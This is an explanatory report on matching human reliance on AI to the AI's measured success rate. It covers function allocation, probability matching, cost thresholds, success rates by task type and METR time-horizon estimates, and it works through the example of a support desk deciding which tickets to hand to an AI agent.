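# Matching human reliance on AI to the AI's actual success rate

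## Handing tasks to an AI, and what it means to rely on it well

When people and an AI system share a workload, someone has to decide which tasks the AI does. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, call this function allocation and have studied it since the 1950s. When an AI is usually right but sometimes wrong, people can make the mistake of giving it tasks they would have done better themselves, or of keeping tasks it would have done better.

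Suppose a software company's support desk has 100 tickets waiting, each a written request from a customer. The team lead can give each ticket to her staff or to an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to read the ticket and write the reply. An audit of past tickets showed that the agent resolves 70% of them correctly, while her staff, several of whom are new, resolve 60%.

Three quantities describe her position. The AI's success rate, *a*, is the probability that the AI does a task of a stated kind correctly, so here *a* = 0.7. The person's success rate, *h*, is the same probability for a member of staff, 0.6. The share handed over, *r*, is the fraction of tasks of that kind that the AI does. If the tickets she sends to the agent are no easier or harder than the ones she keeps, the team's expected success is

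team success = *r* × *a* + (1 − *r*) × *h*

With 50 tickets on each side, this comes to 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.65, or 65 tickets resolved. The formula treats every ticket as equally important and leaves out the time people spend checking the agent's replies. It also depends on the qualifier "of a stated kind", because an average of 70% could combine 95% on password resets with 30% on billing disputes. In that case, each kind of ticket needs its own *a*, *h* and *r*.

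On any given morning, the agent and the staff determine *a* and *h*, and the lead chooses only *r*. So she can know *a* exactly and still choose *r* badly. Knowing that the agent is right 70% of the time doesn't mean she should send it 70 of the 100 tickets, a habit psychologists call probability matching.

### Before or after the answer

The lead can let the agent reply straight to the customer, which is delegation, or have it draft a reply that a member of staff reads and then sends or throws away, which is adoption. Both are forms of reliance, which means acting on the AI's work, but the decisions are based on different information. The lead delegates before any reply exists, so she decides from the agent's past record and the text of the ticket. The member of staff also has the draft, perhaps with a confidence score, but has to spend time reading it.

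Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, observed the same people making both decisions. They ran a trivia tournament in which 23 experienced players formed nine teams and picked teammates from 16 AI agents, whose accuracy ranged from 30% to 80%. On some questions, the first player to buzz answered for the team, and a wrong answer shut the team out of that question. An AI teammate could buzz on its own, and the players could only control it by muting it, so this part of the game measured delegation. When one agent buzzed in with "Willy Wonka" at 90% confidence and the answer was Christ, its team immediately asked to mute it for the rest of the game.

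Other questions measured adoption. The team first gave its own answer, then saw two AI teammates' answers, with confidence scores and explanations, before choosing a final answer. Muted agents still made suggestions on these questions, so a team could refuse to let an agent act but still use its suggestions.

Teams tended to rely on the AI too much when delegating and too little when they could see its answers. In the delegation part, 73% of muting decisions came later than they would have under a policy with perfect foresight, so teams mostly let weak agents play too long. When teams could see the AI's answers, they missed 3.9% of their opportunities to use a correct one and were misled by a wrong one at a rate of 1.7%. The rate of under-reliance rose to 64.5% when one of the two AI teammates repeated the team's own wrong answer.

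Gor and colleagues count late muting as over-reliance, which is a little harsh, because a team that knows nothing about an agent at the start has to watch it fail before it can tell that the agent is weak. From here on, this report uses a fairer standard. Over-reliance means relying on the AI more than would give the best expected result with the information available, and under-reliance means relying on it less. Even with late muting, eight of the nine teams scored more points per game than they would have with their agents left on. A desk that knows its staff are good at vetting drafts should not assume that its lead is good at choosing which tickets to delegate.

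### From fixed lists to misuse and disuse

The earliest work on the problem came from air traffic control. Fitts, Henneman and colleagues (1951), in *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, asked which functions people should perform and which machines should, and listed what each did better. They judged people better at noticing faint sights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing a great deal of information for a long time, reasoning inductively and exercising judgement. They judged machines better at responding quickly and forcefully, doing repetitive work, storing information briefly, reasoning deductively and doing many things at once.

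De Winter and Dodou (2011) explain in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* that someone who takes the list literally automates whatever machines do better and leaves the rest to people. In the notation above, *r* is 1 for every function where *a* exceeds *h*, and 0 otherwise.

The list drew objections for decades. It has no place for tasks that both parties do well, or that neither does, and it divides the tasks only once, although conditions change during the work. The deepest objection, which de Winter and Dodou trace to Sidney Dekker and David Woods among others, is that people and computers do not have fixed strengths, because automating one task changes how people perform the tasks around it. At the support desk, staff who see only the tickets that the agent could not handle may get out of practice on ordinary ones, in which case *h* falls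 as *r* rises. De Winter and Dodou still defend the list as a good approximation, since people on the whole automate what machines do better. But they defend it as a theory that explains allocations people have already made, not as the guide to engineering decisions that the lead needs.

She also needs numbers. Jamieson and Skraaning quote Price's 1985 complaint that methods of function allocation presumed large quantities of data on human performance that did not exist and "probably never will". A support desk is better placed to collect data than the designers Price had in mind, because every ticket and reply leaves a written record, and someone can grade a sample.

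The numbers may not stay true. Fitts and colleagues cautioned that nobody could foresee what machines would later be able to do. More than sixty years later, Sheridan's *Automation as alien* called their list "now well out of date" because sensors and computers had overtaken people on many of the points where Fitts had judged people better.

Once automation is in place, an operator can often switch it on or off. *Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) defines four terms for how people handle automation. Use is when an operator voluntarily switches it on or off. Misuse is over-reliance, which can lead people to stop monitoring the automation properly or to make biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting or underusing it. Abuse is when designers and managers automate functions without due regard for the effect on human performance, leaving the operator with whatever tasks the machine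 doesn't do.

Parasuraman and Riley name false alarms as a common cause of disuse, and even a good detector can produce many of them when what it looks for is rare. Suppose one ticket in 100 comes from a fraudster, and a detector flags every fraudulent ticket along with 5% of the honest ones. It will flag about six tickets in 100, five of them honest. Staff who learn from experience that most flags are wrong may begin to ignore them all, including the correct ones. The fault lies with whoever set the detector's threshold without considering how rare fraud is.

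### Trust and reliance

The terms misuse and disuse describe how people behave but don't explain why. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, attribute much of this behaviour to trust. They open with cases of both failures. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper mill operators, by contrast, rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

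Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, a machine or a person, will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose, whereas reliance is a behaviour. They connect the two with a chain taken from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions turn into behaviour as circumstances allow. This chain can break at any link. An operator may trust the automation but have no time to engage it, or may find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Workload and confidence in one's own skill also affect reliance, whatever the level of trust.

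Later evidence bears them out on this point. Drnec, Marathe and colleagues (2016), in *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience*, reviewed the research and found no unique mapping from levels of trust to patterns of use. People have reported high trust in an automated system and then chosen to run the process by hand. Others have reported low trust and leaned on a poor system anyway, especially under a heavy workload. A lead who surveys her staff about their trust in the agent will therefore not learn from the answers how many of its drafts they send. She has to count the drafts. (Research on alarms uses "reliance" more narrowly, for taking an alarm's silence to mean that all is well, and "compliance" for acting when it sounds. Here the word keeps its wide sense.)

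Lee and See's best-known proposal is that trust should match what the automation can do. They call this calibration and credit the idea to Muir (1987) and Lee and Moray (1994). Their diagram plots trust against capability, with a diagonal line marking calibrated trust. Overtrust lies above the line and leads to misuse, while distrust lies below it and leads to disuse.

Resolution and specificity also matter. Resolution is how much trust changes when capability changes. A person with poor resolution trusts an excellent system about as much as a mediocre one. Specificity is the degree to which trust applies to a particular function at a particular time, rather than to the whole system over the long run. A lead with high specificity might trust the agent on password resets but doubt it on billing disputes.

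However, the diagonal relates trust only to the automation's capability and leaves out *h*. Two leads may both correctly believe that an agent is right 70% of the time, but they should use it differently if one has staff who resolve 60% of tickets and the other has staff who resolve 90%. Lee and See recognize that self-confidence affects reliance, but their standard for appropriate trust doesn't compare the automation with the person. Trust is also an attitude, with no natural scale on which it could equal 0.7, whereas a belief about *a* has one. From here on, "calibrated" therefore describes stated probabilities that match observed frequencies, so that about 70% of the tasks given a 70% chance of success do succeed.

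### One system, many kinds of task

Much of this vocabulary was developed for machines with a single job. An autopilot flies the aircraft, so a pilot's experience of it is mostly experience of the function that matters. A general-purpose AI system does many kinds of work through the same text box. Within one hour, the support agent may look up a refund rule, translate a complaint and interpret a screenshot of an error message, with a different *a* for each task. The lead may not be able to tell from the look of the replies which success rate applies.

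People tend to carry their opinion of such a system from one kind of task to the next. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, had 240 participants work with one simulated AI on grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. The experimenters scripted the AI's outputs so that its accuracy was fixed within each task and differed between tasks. Participants who ended one task with an estimate of the AI's accuracy 10 points higher began the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. (The experiment's "delegation" consisted of accepting the AI's output or acting independently, which makes it closer to adoption in the sense used here.)

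Biswas and colleagues compare this with a rational user who starts afresh at each task. That benchmark is arguably too strict, because some carry-over is sensible if systems that do well at one kind of work tend to do well at others. The result shows that an estimate formed on grammar carries over into travel planning, where it may be wrong, but it does not by itself show that 3 or 4 points is too much. For the lead, a week of flawless password resets is weak evidence about billing disputes, though it will probably feel stronger to her than it is.

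The rates also change over time. The list of 1951 took decades to go out of date, but the vendor of a support agent can replace the underlying model within months. An audit from the spring may then describe a model that is no longer in use. The new model may be better on average but worse on some kinds of ticket, so the lead cannot just raise all her estimates. Meanwhile, her staff still act on opinions they formed about the old model.

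The lead with her 100 tickets faces a question of arithmetic: how much should she and her staff rely on the agent, given *a*, *h* and whatever she can tell about each ticket? There is also a question about human behavior, which is how much people in their position actually rely on it.

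## Should the share handed over equal the success rate?

When the lead cannot tell one ticket from another, the answer is no. Collecting the terms in *r* turns the formula for team success into

team success = *h* + *r* × (*a* − *h*)

Expected success follows a straight line from *h*, when the staff do everything, to *a*, when the agent does. Each extra ticket she hands over changes it by the same amount, *a* − *h*, so the best share is all the tickets if *a* is higher than *h* and none if it is lower. If the two are equal, any share will do.

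With *a* = 0.7 and *h* = 0.6, a lead who matches sends the agent 70 tickets and can expect 67 correct replies. If she sends it all 100, she can expect 70. If her staff are more experienced and *h* = 0.8, matching gives 73 correct replies, while keeping every ticket gives 80. Matching has her send 70 tickets in both cases because *r* depends only on *a*, not on how good her staff are.

The loss from matching has a simple form. With *r* = *a*, team success is *a*² + (1 − *a*) × *h*. When the AI is better, the best the team can do is *a*, and subtracting gives

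loss = (1 − *a*) × (*a* − *h*)

This is the share she wrongly kept, multiplied by the gap in success rates. When the person is better, the best is *h*, and the loss is the share she wrongly sent, multiplied by the gap:

loss = *a* × (*h* − *a*)

| AI's success rate, *a* | Person's success rate, *h* | Team success with matching | Best team success | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.03 |
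| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.02 |
| 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.07 |
| 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.16 |

Matching does the most harm when the AI is mediocre and the person is good. It does little harm when the AI is excellent and the person is not, because the lead then keeps very few tickets.

The same line applies to adoption if the person cannot tell which of the AI's answers are right. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) gives a formula for people who form their own judgement and then receive the AI's. The final answer is correct if both were right, if the person was right and rejected wrong advice, or if the person was wrong and took correct advice. If the person takes correct and incorrect advice at the same rate *f*, the formula reduces to *h* + *f* × (*a* − *h*), where *h* is the person's success rate and *a* is the AI's. The person should therefore always take the advice if the AI is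 more accurate than they are, and never if it is less accurate.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants did worse than if they had always followed a fairly accurate AI. Always following it would have been the appropriate choice on 75% of trials, because the AI was right that often. Participants who saw only its overall advice made the appropriate choice on 61.8% of trials. With explanations and separate advice for each type of input, that rose to 66.9%, mainly because participants agreed with the AI more often. They showed no detectable improvement at overriding it when it was wrong. An override was more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one.

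### Costs and stakes

We have assumed so far that a reply from the agent costs the same as one from the staff. In practice the agent's reply usually costs less, and the saving may be worth a small drop in quality.

Let *V* be the value of a success, meaning the whole difference to the desk between a ticket that someone resolves and one that someone botches. It includes both the benefit of getting the reply right and the harm of getting it wrong. The lead should delegate when *V* × *a* minus the agent's cost exceeds *V* × *h* minus the staff's cost, which rearranges to

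delegate when *a* > *h* − (own cost − AI cost) / *V*

Suppose a reply costs $5 if staff write it and $0.50 if the agent does, and a success is worth $30. If staff succeed on 80% of tickets (*h* = 0.8), the threshold is 0.8 − 4.50/30 = 0.65. The agent's success rate is 0.7, which is above the threshold, so all 100 tickets should go to the agent even though staff succeed more often. Staff would produce 80 successes worth $2,400 and cost $500, leaving $1,900. The agent would produce 70 successes worth $2,100 and cost $50, leaving $2,050.

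If a success is worth $60 instead, the threshold rises to 0.725 and the staff should do the work. The better choice changes from the agent to the staff at $45, where the staff's ten extra successes per 100 tickets are worth exactly the $450 that the agent saves. As the value of a success rises further, the cost term shrinks towards zero and the rule approaches a simple comparison of *a* with *h*. If the AI costs more than the staff, the threshold is above *h*.

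Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification Under AI*, build this trade-off into a model of a worker who decides whether to delegate and how carefully to check the result. Without any checking, their equations give the threshold above. In their main numerical example, the worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. A success brings the worker a benefit of 8, a failure brings a loss of 6, and the AI costs nothing to run. The value of a success is therefore 14, and the AI's lower success rate costs the worker 0.1 × 14 = 1.4 per task. A worker whose own effort costs more than 1.4 does better by delegating. (Checking shifts this threshold, and an employer who values success differently may wish the worker had not delegated.)

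Huang and colleagues also point out that a tiny improvement in the AI can move the best share from 0 to 1, because the worker's payoff is linear in the share delegated. At the desk with $30 tickets, the threshold is 0.65, so an update that lifts the agent's success rate from 64% to 66% changes the right number of tickets to send from none to all 100. A lead might reasonably see that as an overreaction and prefer to move gradually. She would lose very little by doing so, because near the threshold sending every ticket is almost exactly as good as sending none. At 66%, sending all 100 is worth only $30 more.

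### When a split is right

The right share does equal the success rate in one case. Suppose the agent is certain to get 70 of 100 tickets right and the other 30 wrong, and the lead can tell which are which. She should then send it the 70 and keep the 30. If her staff resolve 60% of those 30, the team gets 70 + 18 = 88 tickets right.

The share handed over is still 0.7, as it was under matching, but the team resolves 21 more tickets because the lead chose the right 70. A lead who picks 70 tickets at random gets 67 resolved instead of 88, and an observer who looked only at *r* could not tell the two leads apart. Real tickets are rarely certain either way, and real leads can sort them only partly, so the best share for a lead who can sort will usually differ from 0, 1 and *a*.

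Other things can justify a split even when every ticket looks the same. Staff who are better than the agent may have time for only 40 tickets, so the other 60 go to the agent. The lead may want to send a few tickets to a new agent just to learn its success rate. She may also divide the work to limit the damage from a bad update that ruins every reply on the same day, a risk that expected success does not capture. There is no reason to expect any of these considerations to give the agent 70% of the tickets.

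Costs may also not rise in proportion to the share handed over. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) considers what share of an AI agent's actions should go ahead without human review. If every unreviewed action carries the same expected harm, it is again best to review every action when that harm exceeds the cost of a review, and none otherwise. But errors can spread, as when a support agent records a refund that never happened and then relies on that record when the customer writes again. The harm per unreviewed action then grows with the share left unreviewed, so the best share can lie between none and all.

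The model's best share of unreviewed actions is 78% when harm per action is about a third of the review cost, and 8% when harm is 80% of the review cost. These figures illustrate a conceptual model and don't come from data, but they show how much the best share can vary while staying between none and all. Huang and colleagues also find that partial delegation can be best when they replace the linear cost of delegating with a curved one.

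### Searchers with a faulty satnav

Competition can make matching rational. In *Competitive Search with a Faulty Satnav (GPS)*, Alpern and Broom (2026) imagine a group of people racing from a junction to find a treasure at the end of one of several roads. Everyone has the same satnav, which points to the correct road with a known probability. Each searcher chooses how likely to be to follow it. Those who arrive first share the treasure equally, and the rest get nothing.

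Suppose 100 searchers choose between two roads, one of which leads to a treasure that everyone on that road will split equally. A satnav picks the right road 70% of the time. If 80 searchers follow it, each has a 70% chance of getting an eightieth of the treasure, or 0.88% on average. Each of the 20 on the other road has a 30% chance of getting a twentieth, or 1.5% on average, so some followers would do better to switch. If only 60 follow the satnav, following is better, because a follower expects 1.17% and everyone else expects 0.75%. When 70 follow and 30 don't, every searcher expects 1%. Nobody can then gain by changing roads, so this is an equilibrium, and the share of searchers who follow the satnav equals its success rate.

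Alpern and Broom prove that searchers in any finite group should follow the satnav somewhat more often than it is right, and that this excess disappears as the group grows. With five searchers and four roads, each searcher should follow the satnav with probability 0.53 if it is right half the time, and 0.78 if it is right three quarters of the time.

Ecologists have a similar result for animals spread over several feeding sites. Each animal does best where the food per animal is greatest, so the number of animals at each site can end up proportional to the food there.

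The result depends on searchers competing for a shared prize, and the support desk has no such competition. A correct reply to one customer is worth just as much when the agent has also answered 69 others correctly. Even in the satnav problem, a lone searcher with one chance to pick the right road should follow the pointer every time, as long as it is more accurate than a random guess. Alpern and Broom do not dispute that matching is usually a mistake.

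### Whether people match

Psychologists have mostly studied matching in tasks where it is clearly a mistake. In the classic experiment, people repeatedly predict which of two lights, green or blue, will come on. If the green light comes on at random 70% of the time, someone who always predicts green is right 70% of the time. Many people instead predict green on about 70% of trials and blue on the rest, and they are right only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. The loss formula gives the same 12-point drop (0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12), with *h* = 0.3 because predicting blue is right 30% of the time.

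Wozny, Beierholm and Shams (2010), in *Probability Matching as a Computational Strategy Used in Perception*, found signs of the same habit in a task that involves hardly any deliberate choice. Participants heard bursts of noise, saw flashes of light and pointed to where each came from. To do this well, they had to judge whether the sound and the light shared a source. Matching was the best fit for 82 of the 110 people whose responses clearly favoured one of three strategies. These 82 seemed to treat the sound and light as sharing a source at a rate close to the probability that they did, instead of always choosing the more likely interpretation. The evidence is indirect because it depends on which of three statistical models best fitted each person's pointing.

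Ellerby and Tunney, in *Probability Matching on a Simple Simulated Foraging Task*, describe probability matching as an instinctive response that people can sometimes overrule. Another explanation is that people look for patterns even in random sequences. If the lights did follow a pattern, someone who worked it out could beat 70%, and would have to predict blue some of the time to do so. A lead who holds back 30 tickets may likewise believe that she is picking out the ones the agent would get wrong. She is right to hold them back if she can do that, but if her picks are no better than chance, she is matching without knowing it.

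People also match when the information comes from a machine. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995), 138 undergraduates did a demanding manual task that was interrupted by alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students answered alarms at roughly the rate at which the alarms were true. The other 10% or so answered all or none.

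The minority had the better strategy, provided they chose the right extreme. If 25 of 100 alarms are true, someone who answers a random quarter of the alarms will catch about six real emergencies and miss nineteen. Answering every alarm is better if catching an emergency is worth more than four interruptions, and answering none is better if it is worth less. The alarms also varied in urgency, from green to red, so students who answered only some were not necessarily choosing at random, but urgency alone would not explain why their response rates tracked the share of true alarms.

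The students could not check an alarm against evidence of their own, but a member of staff reading a draft reply usually can check it. The evidence for matching is weaker in such cases. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, ran three experiments with 40, 37 and 36 people. Participants judged whether blue or orange dots were more common in images that mixed the two in a ratio of about 52 to 48. They did 100 trials alone and 100 with an automated aid, which gave its answer before the image appeared. The researchers told them that the aid was right 93% of the time.

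The aid raised participants' accuracy from roughly 84% to 90%. They would have reached 93% by copying its answer every time, and could have done even better by combining its answers with what they saw.

Bartlett and McCarley compared this performance with seven strategies for combining two judgements, including "best decides", in which whoever is more accurate makes every decision; matching, in which the person defers to the aid 93% of the time; and "coin flip", in which chance settles each disagreement. They scored each strategy on sensitivity, which measures how well someone separates two categories. Pure guessing scores 0, and the aid scored 3. Across all three experiments, participants came closest to matching, scoring 0.11 below it. They scored 0.29 below "best decides", 0.27 above "coin flip", and a full point below the ideal combination of both judgements.

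The details of participants' answers don't support the conclusion that they were matching. If they had deferred to the aid 93% of the time, they would have leaned very heavily towards orange after it answered orange and towards blue after it answered blue. They leaned in those directions, but much less heavily. When Bartlett and McCarley estimated how often each person deferred, the rates were spread almost evenly between never and always, with no cluster around 93%.

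In another account, which fitted the data about as well, each person sets a standard for how much orange they need to see before answering "orange". They lower it when the aid's answer is orange and raise it when the answer is blue, but only by about half as much as they should. Bartlett and McCarley prefer this account because it describes a consistent mistake, whereas the matching explanation requires people to have no common tendency. They still recommend the matching formula as a rough way to predict how well people will do with an aid, since it works for that purpose even if nobody matches.

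Later work, such as *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task*, also found that people use aids inefficiently. A doctoral thesis that McCarley supervised, *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* (2018), compared aids that were right 60%, 85% and 96% of the time. Participants came closest to the best possible performance with the weakest aids. The best use of a nearly worthless aid is to ignore it, so people who underuse every aid will do close to the best possible with a bad one, and the result is not a sign of skill.

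However, people do not always ignore a bad aid. In *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, Wiczorek and Meyer (2019) had 80 students sort good products from faulty ones. Working alone, the students had a sensitivity of about 1.8. Half then got a good aid, with a sensitivity of 2.6, and half got a poor one, with 1.05. They should have followed the good aid completely and ignored the poor one. Instead, students with the good aid reached a sensitivity of only 2.0, or 2.5 if they learned after each decision whether they had been right. Those with the poor aid reached 1.6, which was worse than working alone, and feedback did not help them.

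Strict matching would have given about 2.5 with the good aid and 1.3 with the poor one. The students mixed their own judgement with the aid's, but they relied on it less than matching would require, except in the group with a good aid and feedback. Wiczorek and Meyer suspect that the students saw the task as teamwork, in which both sides should contribute. They advise pairing people with an aid only when the two have different strengths, for example because they use different evidence. Otherwise, they say, the better of the two should do the whole task.

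### What should match

The lead should match her belief, rather than the share of tickets she hands over, to the agent's success rate. If the agent resolves 70% of tickets, she should believe that it resolves 70%. The share she hands over should depend on that belief and on how good her staff are, what each option costs and how much a success is worth.

For a single decision, even the belief need not be exact. With a threshold of 0.65, a lead who thinks the agent succeeds 68% of the time and one who thinks it succeeds 90% of the time will both hand over every ticket. An accurate number becomes useful when the same lead faces several thresholds. Suppose her staff resolve 80% of tickets of every kind, the agent resolves 70%, and using the agent saves $4.50 a ticket. The threshold is then 0.575 for routine tickets, where a success is worth $20, and 0.755 for complaints from large customers,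 where a success is worth $100. She should send the agent all the routine tickets and none of the complaints. If she thought the agent succeeded 50% of the time, she would send it neither kind, and if she thought it succeeded 80% of the time, she would send it both.

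## Success on average and success on a particular task

The audit's figure of 70% is the agent's average success rate across a whole queue of tickets. Suppose the queue holds 50 account tickets, mostly password resets, and 50 billing tickets. The agent resolves 95% of the account tickets and 45% of the billing tickets, which averages to 70%. The staff resolve 65% of each type.

A lead who knows only the average compares 0.70 with 0.65 and sends the agent everything. She has applied the rule correctly to a correct number, and the team can expect 70 successes. If she sends the agent only the account tickets and gives the billing tickets to her staff, the team can expect

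0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.65 = 0.80

So even if she is right about the agent's average success rate, relying on it can lead to ten more failed tickets in every 100. The extra failures come from billing tickets, which make up half the queue and where the agent's success rate is 20 points lower than her staff's (0.5 × 0.20 = 0.10).

Splitting the queue helps only because the agent has a higher success rate than the staff on one kind of ticket and a lower rate on the other. If the staff resolved 40% of both account and billing tickets, the agent would be better at both, and a lead who hadn't noticed the difference between the two kinds would lose nothing.

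### As many success rates as groupings

An AI has a different set of success rates for every way of sorting its tasks into groups. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, define calibration in a way that makes the sorting explicit. Their definition concerns the probabilities that a classifier gives to its possible answers, but it carries over to forecasts of an AI's success. Choose any rule that puts each task in a group. A forecaster is calibrated relative to that grouping if, for every task,

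stated chance of success = average chance of success in the task's group

The coarsest grouping puts all tasks together, and a lead who gives every ticket a 70% chance is calibrated relative to it. The finest grouping puts each distinguishable task in its own group, so a calibrated forecaster would have to state the true chance for each one. A lead who says 95% for account tickets and 45% for billing tickets falls between the two.

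So far "calibrated" has had its usual meaning in machine learning, where researchers group tasks by the stated probability and compare it with each group's success rate. The lead who says 70% for every ticket passes that test perfectly, but her forecasts don't help her decide which tickets to send.

Philosophers and statisticians call the choice of group the reference class problem. Suppose a customer writes in German, late on a Friday, to ask why an invoice charged her twice. The agent might resolve 45% of billing tickets, 80% of tickets in German and 70% of Friday-night tickets, and her message belongs to all three groups. All three figures can be correct, because each is based on a different idea of which tickets are similar to hers.

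If the lead knew every success rate exactly, dividing the tickets into finer groups could never lead to fewer successes, because she could still treat two groups alike. Suppose 20 of the 50 billing tickets ask for refunds, and the agent resolves 75% of those but only 25% of the other 30. Sending it the refunds as well would add two successes (20 × 0.10) and bring the total to 82.

But she has to estimate the rates. If she grades 200 past replies, her estimate of the overall rate has a margin of error of about 6 points. If she divides those replies evenly among 20 groups, each group has ten and the margin grows to about 28 points, too wide to tell 75% from 65%. So she should split a group only when she has reason to think the agent is better than her staff on one part and worse on the other, and when she can grade enough replies to check. She also has to be able to recognise the group from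 the ticket before anyone answers it.

Some differences between tickets don't appear in the text at all. A member of staff may remember yesterday's phone call with the customer, which raises *h* on that ticket without leaving any trace that the lead could sort by. (Nalisnick and colleagues show that the same gap limits systems that assign tasks automatically.)

### Resolution and specificity

In Lee and See's terms, the lead with the correct average is calibrated overall. But her trust has no resolution, because her estimate stays at 70% while the agent's capability drops from 95% on one ticket to 45% on the next. Her trust also lacks specificity, because it applies to the agent as a whole instead of to its work on account tickets.

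Suppose a second lead thinks the agent resolves 80% of account tickets and 30% of billing tickets. Both estimates are 15 points too low, and they imply an overall rate of 55%. In a survey about the agent's overall success rate, she would rank as the worse informed of the two leads. But she correctly gives account tickets to the agent and billing tickets to the staff, because 80% is above the staff's 65% and 30% is below it. Her team resolves 80 tickets, ten more than the team whose lead knows the average.

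Her advantage is discrimination, the ability to tell which tasks the AI will do better than the person. Her errors would reduce the number of successes only if one put her estimate of the agent's success rate on the wrong side of the staff's rate. For example, if she thought that the agent resolved only 60% of account tickets, she would keep the whole queue for the staff and get 65 successes.

### Graded samples and public benchmarks

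The most direct way to estimate *a* is to grade the agent's replies to a sample of the desk's own tickets. These tickets come from the right customers and concern the right products, and the grading uses the desk's own standard of a good answer.

A measured success rate can still be misleading about the next ticket. A small sample can miss rare failures. An agent that fails on one ticket in ten, for example, will get 30 in a row right about 4% of the time. An old sample may describe a different model. And once the lead delegates selectively, the everyday records are no longer a fair sample. If she sends the agent only account tickets, its record will show a 95% success rate, and a new lead who reads that figure may conclude that the agent is ready for billing. To keep the estimate accurate, the desk has to go on testing the agent on tickets it would not normally send.

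A desk that has no graded tickets may turn to public benchmarks, standard sets of tasks on which developers compare their models. These tasks tend to be tidy, because a program has to be able to score the answers. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, warns that its own tasks come with complete instructions and a clear criterion of success, whereas most jobs involve other people and results that no program can score. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of by automatic tests.

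Even a benchmark on the right subject may be a poor guide to a model's success on a particular task. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) tested models on many prediction tasks, including several built from the same dataset. A model's performance varied greatly between tasks on the same data, and broad subject expertise didn't explain the variation. Success at predicting some fields of a dataset often didn't carry over to another field. By analogy, an agent that is good at deciding whether a customer is owed a refund may be bad at working out the amount for the same ticket.

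### Time horizons as success rates

The length of a task is an easy substitute for a test, because a lead can often guess how long a job would take a person. METR's best-known measure is based on task length. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defined an AI's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to do tasks that the AI completes with a 50% success rate. The 80% horizon is defined the same way for an 80% success rate. Both horizons refer to human working time, and the AI usually finishes much sooner.

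To find the horizons, METR has an agent attempt many tasks, mostly in software, and fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and keeps predicted success between 0 and 1. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write METR's original model as

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* × log₂(*t*)

where *p* is the chance of success and *t* is the task's length for a person. The ratio *p* / (1 − *p*) is the odds of success, so 50% means odds of 1 and 80% means odds of 4. The number *α* reflects how capable the AI is, and *β* how quickly its odds fall each time the length doubles. Two points are enough to fix both, so anyone who knows the 50% and 80% horizons can draw the whole curve.

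For Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR added to its chart in May 2026, the 50% horizon was at least 16 hours. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts its 80% horizon at 4 hours. With these two values the formula becomes very simple. Going from 16 hours to 4 divides the length by four and multiplies the odds by four, so the odds of success are just 16 / *t*, and

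*p* = 16 / (16 + *t*)

with *t* in hours. The model's predicted success rate is 94% on a one-hour task and 67% on an eight-hour task.

Neither horizon is certain, and the table shows how the curve changes if one of them is wrong.

| Task length for a person | Horizons of 16 h (50%) and 4 h (80%) | 16 h and 3 h | 32 h and 4 h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 94% | 91% | 91% |
| 4 hours | 80% | 76% | 80% |
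| 8 hours | 67% | 64% | 72% |
| 16 hours | 50% | 50% | 61% |

The last column matters because 16 hours is a lower bound. METR has too few long tasks to measure beyond that point and labels anything above it unreliable. A longer true 50% horizon would raise predicted success only on tasks longer than 4 hours. If the 80% horizon stays the same, the curve has to be flatter to reach 50% at a longer task length, and a flatter curve is lower on short tasks.

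The human times behind the horizons are also rough. METR averages the times of the few people who completed each task, and uses an expert's estimate for the 29% of tasks without usable measurements. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. By the simple formula above, success on an eight-hour task could then be anywhere from 47% to 82%. The same test hardly changes the estimate of how fast horizons have grown, but someone deciding whether to hand over a task today needs to know how long the horizon is now.

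She also needs *h*, which the curve doesn't provide. METR times people on their successful attempts, so a task can count as eight hours long even if several people tried it and failed. An AI with a 67% chance of succeeding at that task might do better or worse than the person who would otherwise do it.

### Tasks of the same length

According to METR, a 50% horizon of two hours means something between being able to do half of all two-hour tasks and having an even chance on each. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded on every attempt at about a third, failed on every attempt at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

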